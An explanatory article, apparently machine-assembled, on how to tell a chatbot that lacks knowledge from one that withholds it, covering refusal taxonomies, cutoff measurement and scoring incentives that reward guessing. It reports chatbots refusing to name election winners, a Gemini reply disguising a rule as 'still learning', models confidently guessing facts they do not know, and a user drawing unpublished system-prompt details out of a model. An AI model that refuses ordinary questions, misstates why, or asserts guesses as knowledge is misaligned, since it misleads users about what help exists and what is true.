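# Telling apart a chatbot that does not know from one that will not say

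## Why a chatbot may give no answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their replies with a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. A reply that leaves out what the user asked about is a non-answer, and its causes fall into two groups. One is missing knowledge, where the model has not learned the information and has not looked it up. The other is withholding, where the system could give the information but its training, its instructions or a filter stops it. The wording is often much the same in both cases, so the user has to guess the cause.

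Suppose a voter asks a chatbot in early December 2026 who won a state legislative seat in the November 3 midterms. The chatbot replies that it can't help with election results and suggests the state's election office. That reply could have any of five causes.

A chatbot may be unable to name the winner of a legislative race because the vote took place after its training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation page for a model released on September 1, 2026, gives June 2026 as the end of the model's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the matching page for a competing model, gives April 30, 2026. Neither model can have learned the result of a November 2026 election from its training. Even a model with newer data might not have learned the winner's name, because little of its training text would mention a single legislative race. Or it may have learned the name only weakly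 and decline to answer because it is not confident enough that it knows. This is called abstention, and developers increasingly train models to do it because the alternative is a guess.

A rule may instead have blocked the answer. The company that runs the chatbot may have told it not to discuss elections, or a filter may have caught the question and returned a standard message. The last possibility is that the chatbot had a web search tool that would have found the winner but did not use it. This still counts as not knowing, but it is easy to fix.

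Six days before those midterms, a non-answer of this sort made the news. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, asked AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, who won the 2020 presidential election and was referred to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission. Google's separate Gemini app answered that Joe Biden had won. The election was six years old and extremely well documented, so neither recency nor obscurity could explain the difference. Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, collected the reactions. The writer Charles C. Mann had asked AI Mode about 2020 and 2024 within about a minute, in queries that differed by a single digit, and got a winner only for 2024. Another user, Zeke Hausfather, concluded that Google had "specifically prevented" the tool from answering and called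 it political intervention. Google blamed a "technical gap". It said its systems check election answers against news articles or Associated Press data for recent races and against historical records for older ones, and that the check had failed for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races.

That may well be true, but nobody outside Google can confirm it. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, noted that reporters who connected through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada had got direct answers. Google did not explain the difference. Molloy's best guess was that the checking step broke and the system then fell back on sending people elsewhere. If so, the system still withheld an answer it had, because one of its components blocked it, but that doesn't mean anyone intended to hide it.

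### The parts of a chatbot

The causes arise in different parts of a chatbot. The first is the model's training. Most of the information a model can use without outside help comes from a fixed collection of text that ends at some point. The date the developer gives for that point is the stated cutoff. In its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic warns that its models may not be aware of later events.

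The model then learns how to behave, including how to refuse, in a stage called post-training. People or other models write sample requests with suitable replies, and training on comparisons between replies makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind. For *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues searched public datasets of this type for refusals and had annotators label more than 8,600 examples. Companies keep most of their own datasets private, so outsiders cannot look up what a commercial model has learned to decline.

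The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or operator gives the model before the user's first message. It can assign a role, set a tone or put a subject off limits. Users normally do not see it, although some developers publish theirs.

Filters are programs outside the model, often called classifiers, that examine a request or a reply and can block it. Anthropic said at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that it had added safeguards before the general release because people could otherwise misuse the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity. In Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Fable 5* has separate entries for the training data cutoff, the system prompt that the Claude apps use, and how software developers should handle "classifier refusals", for instance by retrying on another Claude model. When a filter blocks a request or a reply, the user may see only an error, whatever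 the model would have written. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, and about 2% of the attempts returned only an error from a safety filter.

Web search fetches pages when a user asks a question and adds their text to what the model reads. It can supply information the model didn't learn in training, but only if the system runs the search.

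From outside, these parts are hard to tell apart. In September 2026, Lotz asked the US government's America.gov chatbot, which runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, about the 2020 election (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). The chatbot answered on a Tuesday and refused the next morning, while a colleague in Arkansas still got Biden's name. By the time the article appeared, it was answering again. The experts Lotz consulted offered several explanations but could not tell which was right. The system prompt could have played a part, the two underlying models might treat the question differently, or some users may have received old replies, since the site stores some for up to two hours. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, pointed out that when a question is borderline "too political", chance can determine whether the chatbot answers. Rumman Chowdhury,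 who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, also thought chance possible, but added that guardrails could be shaping the output to suit the president.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

A refusal is a reply that openly declines to answer. A chatbot may refuse because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because it is withholding an answer. Von Recum and colleagues introduced the distinction between "cannot" and "should not" refusals. Earlier taxonomies had dealt mostly with harmful requests, while a smaller line of research dealt with unanswerable ones. Their 2024 taxonomy covers both, using 16 numbered labels. One label is for replies that are not refusals, and another marks an exception for tasks such as translating text that the user supplies, which leaves 14 kinds of refusal.

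Six of them are "should not" refusals. They rest on a developer's instruction in the system prompt, the law, dangerous information, intellectual property, privacy, or sexual and offensive content. Eight are "cannot" refusals. The model may be unable to produce an image or lack a skill; it may have no personal preferences to report; the question may rest on a false premise. The other four concern missing information, and here the taxonomy makes some useful cuts:

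- *Knowledge cutoff*: the developer collected the training text before the event took place. The paper's example is a recent political event.
- *Training data limits*: the fact existed at the time and could have been in the text, but was not. An obscure detail that sits in a national archive would qualify.
- *Missing context*: the user has left out something the model needs, such as the program it is supposed to repair.
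- *Unknown information*: nobody knows the answer.

A web search can fix the first of these, but it may not help with the archive and cannot help when the user has forgotten to paste in the code.

The scheme covers only some of the reasons a chatbot might not answer the voter's question. A vote held after the model's cutoff falls under knowledge cutoff, an obscure race falls under training data limits, and an operator's rule falls under the developer's instructions. No label covers a model that knows only part of the answer, or a search that never ran. Von Recum and colleagues also left out replies that fail to answer without openly declining, which they regard as a malfunction. AI Mode's referral to the Federal Election Commission was that kind of reply.

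The categories also overlap. If a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image, the model cannot draw one and also should not. The wording of a reply doesn't help much in telling the categories apart either. In one of the paper's examples, the system prompt tells a library assistant not to output the full text of books. When a user asks for one, the assistant replies "Sorry, I can't help with that", although it is refusing because of a rule. When four annotators independently labelled 501 refusals, all four agreed on the category in only 27% of cases. The researchers had chosen varied and unusual examples, so ordinary refusals are probably easier to sort. But part of the disagreement arose because many replies were vague or gave no reason.

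Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, make nearly the same distinction and describe the two kinds of reply as "superficially similar". They built 213 sets of four matched questions. In a typical set, one question might ask how to find the phone number of someone who does not exist, and another might ask for the number of a real person whose privacy is at stake. The other two are near copies that a model ought to answer. The four questions share a topic and form but differ in whether there is a reason to refuse and what that reason is.

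Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals of harmful requests appealed to ethics, 6% cited the model's rules or policies, and only 1% claimed inability. The remaining 23% gave no reason. These were concentrated in older models such as GPT-4o, which gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. So a newer model that refuses a plainly harmful request seldom gives the impression that it doesn't know the answer. The figures may not apply to questions about election results, which are not harmful requests.

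The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) treats a piece of knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs, one for each way of asking. A model lacks the knowledge if the probability P(a | q) that it gives the right answer *a* to question *q* is below a chosen threshold ε for every pair. If only some wordings reach the threshold, the model has the knowledge, but getting the right answer depends on the prompt. One failed question is therefore weak evidence of missing knowledge, and a tester can try only some of the possible wordings.

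### Available or not, open or not

Whether a chatbot has the information is separate from whether its reply is open about the situation. In March 2024, for example, Google restricted Gemini from answering questions about that year's elections. According to TechCentral (2024), the chatbot's reply began "I'm still learning how to answer this question", which made a rule sound like a gap in ability. The table compares this case with the other combinations.

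| | The reply is open about the situation | The reply is not open about it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system could give the information** | America.gov in September 2026: "I do not provide political commentary, including election results" (Lotz) | Gemini in March 2024: "I'm still learning how to answer this question" (TechCentral) |
| **The system does not have the information** | A model with data up to 2023 replies to a question about the 2025 World Series that the event came after its last update (von Recum and colleagues) | A model names a winner for an election that took place after its training data ends |

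The guess in the last cell is the hardest of the four to notice, because it looks like an answer. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* describes how models often make up facts or rely on outdated ones, and sound confident about subjects they have not learned. Lifting a rule against answering can expose more of these guesses. By September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude had begun answering questions about the midterms, and Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a study in which nearly a third of their answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

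Developers sometimes deliberately remove information from the training text. The model then lacks that knowledge because of the developers' choice, so this case does not fit neatly in either row.

What a user should do next depends on why the chatbot gave no answer. If the chatbot lacks the information, the user can search or try another source, but if it is withholding the answer, the user needs to know who set the rule, what it covers, and whether another service applies it. On October 28, a user whom AI Mode had sent to the Federal Election Commission could have gotten the answer at once from the Gemini app, but nothing in the reply indicated this.

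Someone who mistakes a technical fault for censorship loses trust in a company over something nobody intended. Molloy listed reasons why people were ready to think the worst of Google, including a $1 million donation to President Trump's inauguration, but still advised against jumping to conclusions. The opposite mistake attracts less attention. A person who believes Gemini is "still learning" has no reason to suspect a rule against answering, and may stop looking. That could matter more as chatbots take on official business. The next version of America.gov, due in early 2027, is meant to let people complete government forms, including Medicare enrolment. Someone who reads a refusal there as proof that no help exists might give up on a benefit they are owed.

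## How well a model knows where its knowledge ends

When a chatbot gives no answer about a recent event, the simplest explanation is that the event took place after the model's training data ended. A user can check this against three cutoff dates. The stated cutoff is the one the developer publishes. The effective cutoff is the date up to which the model shows knowledge in tests, and finding it takes either a large set of dated questions or access to the probabilities the model assigns to text. The self-reported cutoff, which is the date the model gives when asked, is the easiest to get and the least reliable.

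Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, has a stated cutoff of January 2025. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured an effective cutoff of December 2024, but the model gave April 2024 when they asked it. Someone who got no reply about the November 2024 US election and then asked the model for its cutoff would have wrongly concluded that it could not have learned the result.

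### The dates developers publish

Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for all the company's current models, and Anthropic kept that date when Claude Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November. OpenAI's *Compare models* gives May 18, 2026 for the model the company presents as its most capable, eighteen days after the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives March 2026. The gap between cutoff and release has shrunk, from about seven months for Claude 3 Opus (August 2023 to March 2024) to about two months for Fable 5.1.

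A single cutoff date can hide large differences between subjects. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.7 Flash's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, fourteen months before the stated cutoff. Anthropic publishes one date for the end of a model's training data and another for its "reliable knowledge", though the two are the same for Fable 5.1.

A model may also know about events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable. Companies differ in what the date covers. If it covers only the main body of training text, user preferences collected afterwards for post-training can leak a little information about later events. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no date for some models. A model's release date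 is the only firm limit on how recent its training data can be.

### Finding the cutoff in the model's probabilities

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the distinction between reported and effective cutoffs and a way to measure the second. Their method rests on perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For a text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

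PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token *xᵢ* after reading the ones before it, and the sum runs over all *n* tokens. If a model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Text that closely resembles what the model saw in training gets a low value. Wikipedia pages change constantly, so the version that a model predicts best gives a clue to the age of the text it learned from. The procedure has five steps:

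1. Take 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and download each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month *m*, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest to get P(m). This removes oddities, such as a page that for one month only redirected readers elsewhere.
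4. Rescale the averages so that the best month gets 0 and the worst gets 1: R(m) = (P(m) − P_min) / (P_max − P_min). Perplexities of unrelated models are not comparable, but the shapes of their curves are.
5. Take the month where R(m) is lowest as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point is often broad, so the researchers advise reading it as a range of dates.

The result held when they used only 100 pages instead of 5,000. They also ran a version with New York Times articles, where every document is new rather than a revision of an old one. In that version, the sign of a cutoff is that perplexity starts to rise. For the models they tested, this happened in early 2020, when the web data in the models' training sets ended.

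On Wikipedia, the result depended on the training set. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo are open models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, and all three had their low point in that month. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but its low point was in mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

Cheng and colleagues searched these models' public training data and found two reasons for this. First, most training text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and a crawl from 2023 contains a great deal of much older text, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Second, developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs miss copies that differ in small ways, such as spacing or citation numbers, so old versions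 pile up while the newest official copy typically appears once. The developers of FalconRW, another open model, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model's low point still fell around January 2020 because of copies elsewhere.

Repetition can also make a model's effective cutoff later. The Pile's creators deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on the Pile without these repeats, the sharp low point in March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. A developer who wants a model to be current up to a certain date therefore has to make sure that recent text outweighs older text in the training data.

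This method finds the version of Wikipedia that a model matches best, not the latest fact the model has learned. RedPajama may well have learned some facts from the 2023 copy. The method also needs the probability of every token, so outsiders can apply it to open models but generally not to a commercial chatbot.

### Finding the cutoff with questions

For a commercial chatbot, the alternative is to ask about a long series of dated events and see where the answers stop being right. To do this, Pęzik and colleagues took about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draw about 8,400 candidate questions from them, and checked each one by hand. They kept 1,713, or about seven per week. A question qualified only if nobody could have answered it before the news came out. A question about the date of the Jewish New Year failed because any calendar gives it, but one asking for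 the name of the man shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024 would pass.

Each model received all the questions with an instruction not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it did not know. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. The researchers then put the scores in order of date and ran a changepoint algorithm. This is a program that divides a series into stretches with different averages and pays a penalty for every additional division, so that it marks only clear drops. The last drop is the best estimate of where the model's knowledge ends. Some of the results:

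| Model | Stated by the developer | Reported by the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023, March 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
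| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | none | October 2023 | July 2024 |

The full table has 23 models for which the developer states a cutoff date. The self-reported cutoff was an earlier month than the developer's for 17 of them, the same month for six, and a later month for none. The developers' dates are usually much closer to the measured cutoffs than the self-reported dates are, with exceptions such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores dropped ten months before its stated cutoff.

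Many models' scores drop more than once. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the steps may correspond to phases of training, with a large body of text up to early 2023 and less after that. That may be right for some models, but the scores of at least eleven models from nine companies first drop on either February 19 or February 26, 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have changed their training data in the same week. A shared source of web text that shrank around then would explain the timing better, and so would a change in how hard the questions were.

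The measured dates are somewhat noisy, because a model has a 50% chance of guessing who won a tennis match, and the scoring model sometimes gives full marks to a plausible wrong answer. The main difficulty, though, is that a model may have learned about an event and still refuse to discuss it, because post-training taught it to decline questions about events after a certain date. Its score would drop at that date just as if its knowledge had ended there. Pęzik and colleagues therefore count refusals separately, which shows where a model starts declining but not whether it knew the answer.

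A model can also answer beyond the limits of its knowledge without saying so. In one test, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. That level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's effective cutoff. The model applied older and less protective American thresholds and did not mention that its information might be out of date.

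### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

A date indicates roughly when a model's knowledge ends, but many non-answers concern facts from well before then. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what models know with what they claim to know, fact by fact. Financial analysts test models by having them "forecast" past prices, which is meaningless if the model already knows the prices. One simple safeguard is to ask the model whether it does. To test this safeguard, the researchers built FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 US facts dated between 1999 and 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

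One of the items concerns US inflation in June 2023, which was 3.0%. The model answers four separate prompts about it:

- *Value*: the model chooses between 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.
- *Recall*: the prompt tells the model to recall the figure from memory and to say so if it does not know it. Each of the four values now appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess, which makes eight options.
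- *Predict*: the same eight options, but the prompt asks for a prediction, and the claims are about already knowing the outcome.
- *Dated prediction*: the same again, after the sentence "Assume that today is May 31, 2023."

If a model picks 3.0% in the first prompt and "I do not know this value" in the second, it has denied knowing a fact it got right.

A model could also be right without knowing anything about June 2023. Economic figures often barely change from month to month, and for 47% of the numerical facts, the option closest to the previous month's figure is correct. The researchers leave these facts out when they measure knowledge. They keep the June 2023 item because inflation in May was 4.0% and the closest option, 3.4%, was wrong. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of the months, so for facts about its rate, they measure accuracy separately for increases, cuts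 and unchanged months and average the three. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores one third. This leaves 1,340 controlled facts, of which 1,007 have four options and 333 have three. Guessing would score (1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340, or about 0.27.

| Model | Correct on controlled facts | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
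| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 got 76% of the controlled facts right but claimed to know only 38%, and it correctly answered 61% of those it said it did not know. The first two figures are not strictly comparable, since the claims cover all 2,226 facts. The 76% also includes lucky guesses, and a standard correction for guessing, (0.76 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), lowers it to about 67%, still far above 38%. With the same correction, Llama-3.3-70B knew perhaps 22% of the facts but claimed to know 48%, which is worse than the table suggests. The two small Qwen models did little better than chance while claiming to know about 70%.

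All four of the larger models did better on the facts they claimed to know than on those they said they did not know, even among facts from the same period. GPT-5 was almost always right when it claimed to know something, but its claims not to know were weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

Qian and colleagues also estimated two end dates for each model. Knowledge ends in the last quarter where accuracy stays above

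T = C + ½ (B − C)

where C is the chance level of 0.27 and B is the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. A model that scored 0.67 on those years would have a threshold of 0.47. Claims end in the last quarter where the share of "I know" answers stays above half its 2015 to 2020 level. For GPT-5 both fell in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. After that quarter it disclaimed virtually all of the facts. Before it, GPT-5 disclaimed 46% of them and had the right answer to three quarters of those. So GPT-5 had a good idea of when its knowledge ended and a poor one of which earlier facts it had.

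Llama-3.3-70B shows the opposite failure. Its accuracy fell to chance on questions about dates after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know answers up to the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. If a user asked about an exchange rate from 2022, the model would often have claimed to know the figure when it was in effect guessing.

Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023. On news questions, Pęzik and colleagues found its last drop in September 2023, more than two years after its knowledge of financial figures ran out. A major news event may appear on thousands of pages, while a monthly exchange rate appears on only a few. An effective cutoff therefore applies only to a particular kind of information. The exact quarter also depends on the threshold. With a lower threshold, Llama's gap stayed at six to seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to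 six.

Much of the underclaiming comes from share prices. GPT-5 picked the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. For example, it claimed not to know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly guessed 55.51. Claims and accuracy were much closer for the Federal Reserve's decisions in all four larger models. An election winner is probably more like a rate decision than a share price to the cent, so the gap for ordinary questions may well be smaller than in the headline figures.

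The questions were also multiple-choice, and it is easier to recognize 55.51 among four prices than to produce it unprompted, so GPT-5 might have been unable to answer an open question about Intel. In that case "I do not know" was a reasonable answer, and the correct guess shows a trace of knowledge that would be of little use to someone asking in a chat window. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for free-form answers. They also note that a model can sometimes be right by extending a trend, and their controls rule out only the simplest way of doing this. The effect seems to have been small, since GPT-5 was right about 33% of the disclaimed facts that postdate its knowledge, not far above chance. The study is also limited because the facts all concern the US economy, each model answered each prompt once, and the larger models are no longer the leading ones. OpenAI, for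 instance, has since moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2.

### Why models misreport their own cutoff

A model has no record of its training to consult when a user asks for its cutoff. It produces the date as it does any other answer, from patterns in its training text, and several of these patterns point to a date that is too early.

One reason is that people keep writing about an event for years. When a developer collects the training text, articles, encyclopedias and forum posts have barely covered the last few months before the cutoff, so those months make up a much smaller share of the text than they would if it were collected years later. The old copies that Cheng and colleagues found in Common Crawl reduce that share further.

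A model may also misreport its cutoff because the web is full of text about earlier chatbots, including their replies. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B both reported a cutoff of September 2021, although OpenAI released them in August 2025. September 2021 is also the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, whose answers people copied widely online. OpenChat 3.5, from a different developer, gave the same date. Pęzik and colleagues leave open whether cautious post-training or poor self-assessment caused the GPT-OSS result, but three models reporting the same month suggests that they learned it from text about GPT-3.5.

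Post-training also has an influence. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related question, what year a model treats as the current one. It measures this indirectly through grammar. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and given "In 2090 there", with "will". The implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms (is, are, will) have a higher combined probability than the past forms (was, were). The direct method is to ask the model what year it is, in ten different wordings.

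On 13 base models, which have not yet gone through post-training, the year implied by the grammar test was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues missed by 2.71 years on the same models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Cheng and colleagues set out to find which version of a source a model resembles, not when its training data ended. Still, the grammar test shows that a model's verb tenses indicate fairly accurately when its training data ended, even before any post-training.

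A model's answers to the direct question can come from the sample replies it learns from during fine-tuning, a part of post-training. Before post-training, OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years depending on the wording. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time, which was the most frequent year in the samples. To test whether the samples were the cause, the researchers added a fixed number to every year in them and trained the model again. When they added 200, the model answered 2223. When they removed all samples that contained a year, it settled on 2021.

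A model's answer when asked what year it is therefore depends heavily on a relatively small set of sample replies. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test questions about the cutoff. If answers to those depend on the sample replies in the same way, a company that reuses old sample replies, or has an older model write new ones, would end up with a model that gives too early a cutoff, however recent the rest of its training text is.

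### When the system prompt supplies the date

Developers can get around this by putting the date in the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *system prompts*, the Claude website and mobile apps provide the current date at the start of every conversation. Anthropic does not add these prompts when other businesses use its models through the API, its interface for software developers, so the same model may have the date in one product but not in another.

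Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces the instructions for that model as of November 9, 2026. They give its reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026 and tell it to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would when talking to someone from the current date. When asked about topics such as current officeholders, the model should give its latest information, warn that it may be outdated and point to web search. If a user mentions an event after the cutoff and the model cannot look it up, the model should neither confirm nor deny that the event happened. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 has the same rules with a cutoff of June 2026, and adds that the model should say it doesn't know a name or figure instead of guessing when it has no real basis for an answer.

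Experiments suggest that telling a model to assume a different date can change what it says about its knowledge but leaves the knowledge itself intact. In FinDendro, telling GPT-5 to assume a date before the event cut the share of answers that claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, while accuracy barely moved, from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B behaved similarly, but DeepSeek-V3.2's claims of knowledge rose from 37% to 46%, so the instruction doesn't reliably change even what a model says. Van Adrichem and colleagues used system prompts to tell a version of OLMo2-1B that the year was somewhere between 1900 and 2250. The model had been fine-tuned on such prompts and gave the right year 94.6% of the time when asked, but its verb tenses shifted to match that year in only 1.7% of cases. Among nine newer open models, the best reached 53.3% on verb tenses and none of the others passed 40%.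 All ten are small compared with the models behind the main commercial chatbots, which may do better.

Changing the knowledge cutoff stated in the prompt can also change whether a model answers. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This could mean that the model had learned about the meeting but withheld the date because it was trained to respect the October cutoff. The researchers do not claim this, because in October newspapers were already discussing a November visit, and the model may have guessed the day.

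System prompts sometimes also report events after the training cutoff. The one for Claude Opus 5 contains a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1. It adds that the model knows this only from the notice and should not deny that it happened. The notice lets a model with a May cutoff answer correctly about the suspension, but a user who takes that answer as a sign of how recent the training data are will pick too late a date. Paleka and colleagues mention an earlier Claude prompt that reportedly stated who had become US president in January 2025, for a model whose data ended in November 2024.

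In the Claude apps, the reported cutoff can change during a conversation. Users can switch models partway through, and the Opus 5 prompt includes a warning to the model that earlier messages may give a different cutoff and still be accurate. Anthropic also redirects some questions from Claude Fable 5.2 to Opus 5 for safety reasons, so a person who chose a model with a June cutoff may get a reply from one with a May cutoff.

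Outsiders can see only part of these instructions. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a passage missing from the published prompt, and the model replied that further blocks follow the core prompt, including the rules for web search. Willison concluded that crucial portions remain unpublished. If the model is right, the unpublished portions include those rules, which help determine whether the model looks up a recent event or falls back on its cutoff.

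## How a model comes to say "I don't know"

A chatbot that lacks a fact and does not search for it can abstain, or it can guess, since a language model can always produce a plausible name or date. Telling it not to guess doesn't always help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

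### Why a model guesses before anyone trains it not to

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such answers back to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their proof connects writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Suppose a tester mixes true statements with an equal number of plausible false ones, and counts a statement as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's mistakes on this test set a minimum for the errors in its own writing:

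share of false statements ≥ 2 × (share of mistakes on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid replies and |E| the number of plausible false ones. For a birthday there are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training text. Pretraining tends to push δ toward zero. A model that misjudges 10% of the statements will therefore write false ones at least about 20% of the time.

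Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. The paper proves that a newly pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of its training examples whose fact appears only once. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the corrections for sample size and for the number of possible dates lower this minimum by only about one percentage point.

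A model could avoid all these errors by answering a fixed list of questions and writing "I don't know" to everything else. But such a model would predict text poorly, and pretraining rewards predicting text well. Models therefore have to learn to say "I don't know" reliably largely through post-training.

### What the scoring rewards

Whether post-training teaches a model to abstain depends on what its developers reward. Let p be the model's confidence, meaning the probability that its best answer is right. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. On average, answering earns

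p − c(1 − p)

which is more than zero only if p > c/(1 + c). When a wrong answer costs nothing, the threshold is zero, and even a model with a 5% chance of being right does better by guessing. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

Most tests of language models set no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

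Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40. The second guesses and gets 4 of them right, so it scores 64 to the first model's 60 and ranks higher on the leaderboard, despite giving 36 wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, the second model would score 28.

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so that answering gains points on average only when the model's confidence is above t. (For a threshold of 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Testers could then check whether a model adjusts its answers to the stated threshold. Web search would not remove the problem, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

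This argument about incentives doesn't establish how strongly leaderboards shape what companies do in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about the training itself. It reports that rewarding a model only for right answers often makes its confidence less accurate and leads to more wrong answers on other kinds of problem. The paper's alternative asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and adds a Brier score to the reward. This standard scoring rule penalizes the squared gap between q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model does best on average by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, it loses an average of 0.21 points by stating 30% and 0.57 by stating 90%. Training with this reward improved both accuracy and the confidence estimates.

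Companies can also considerably change how often a model says "I don't know" from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%.

### How often current models guess

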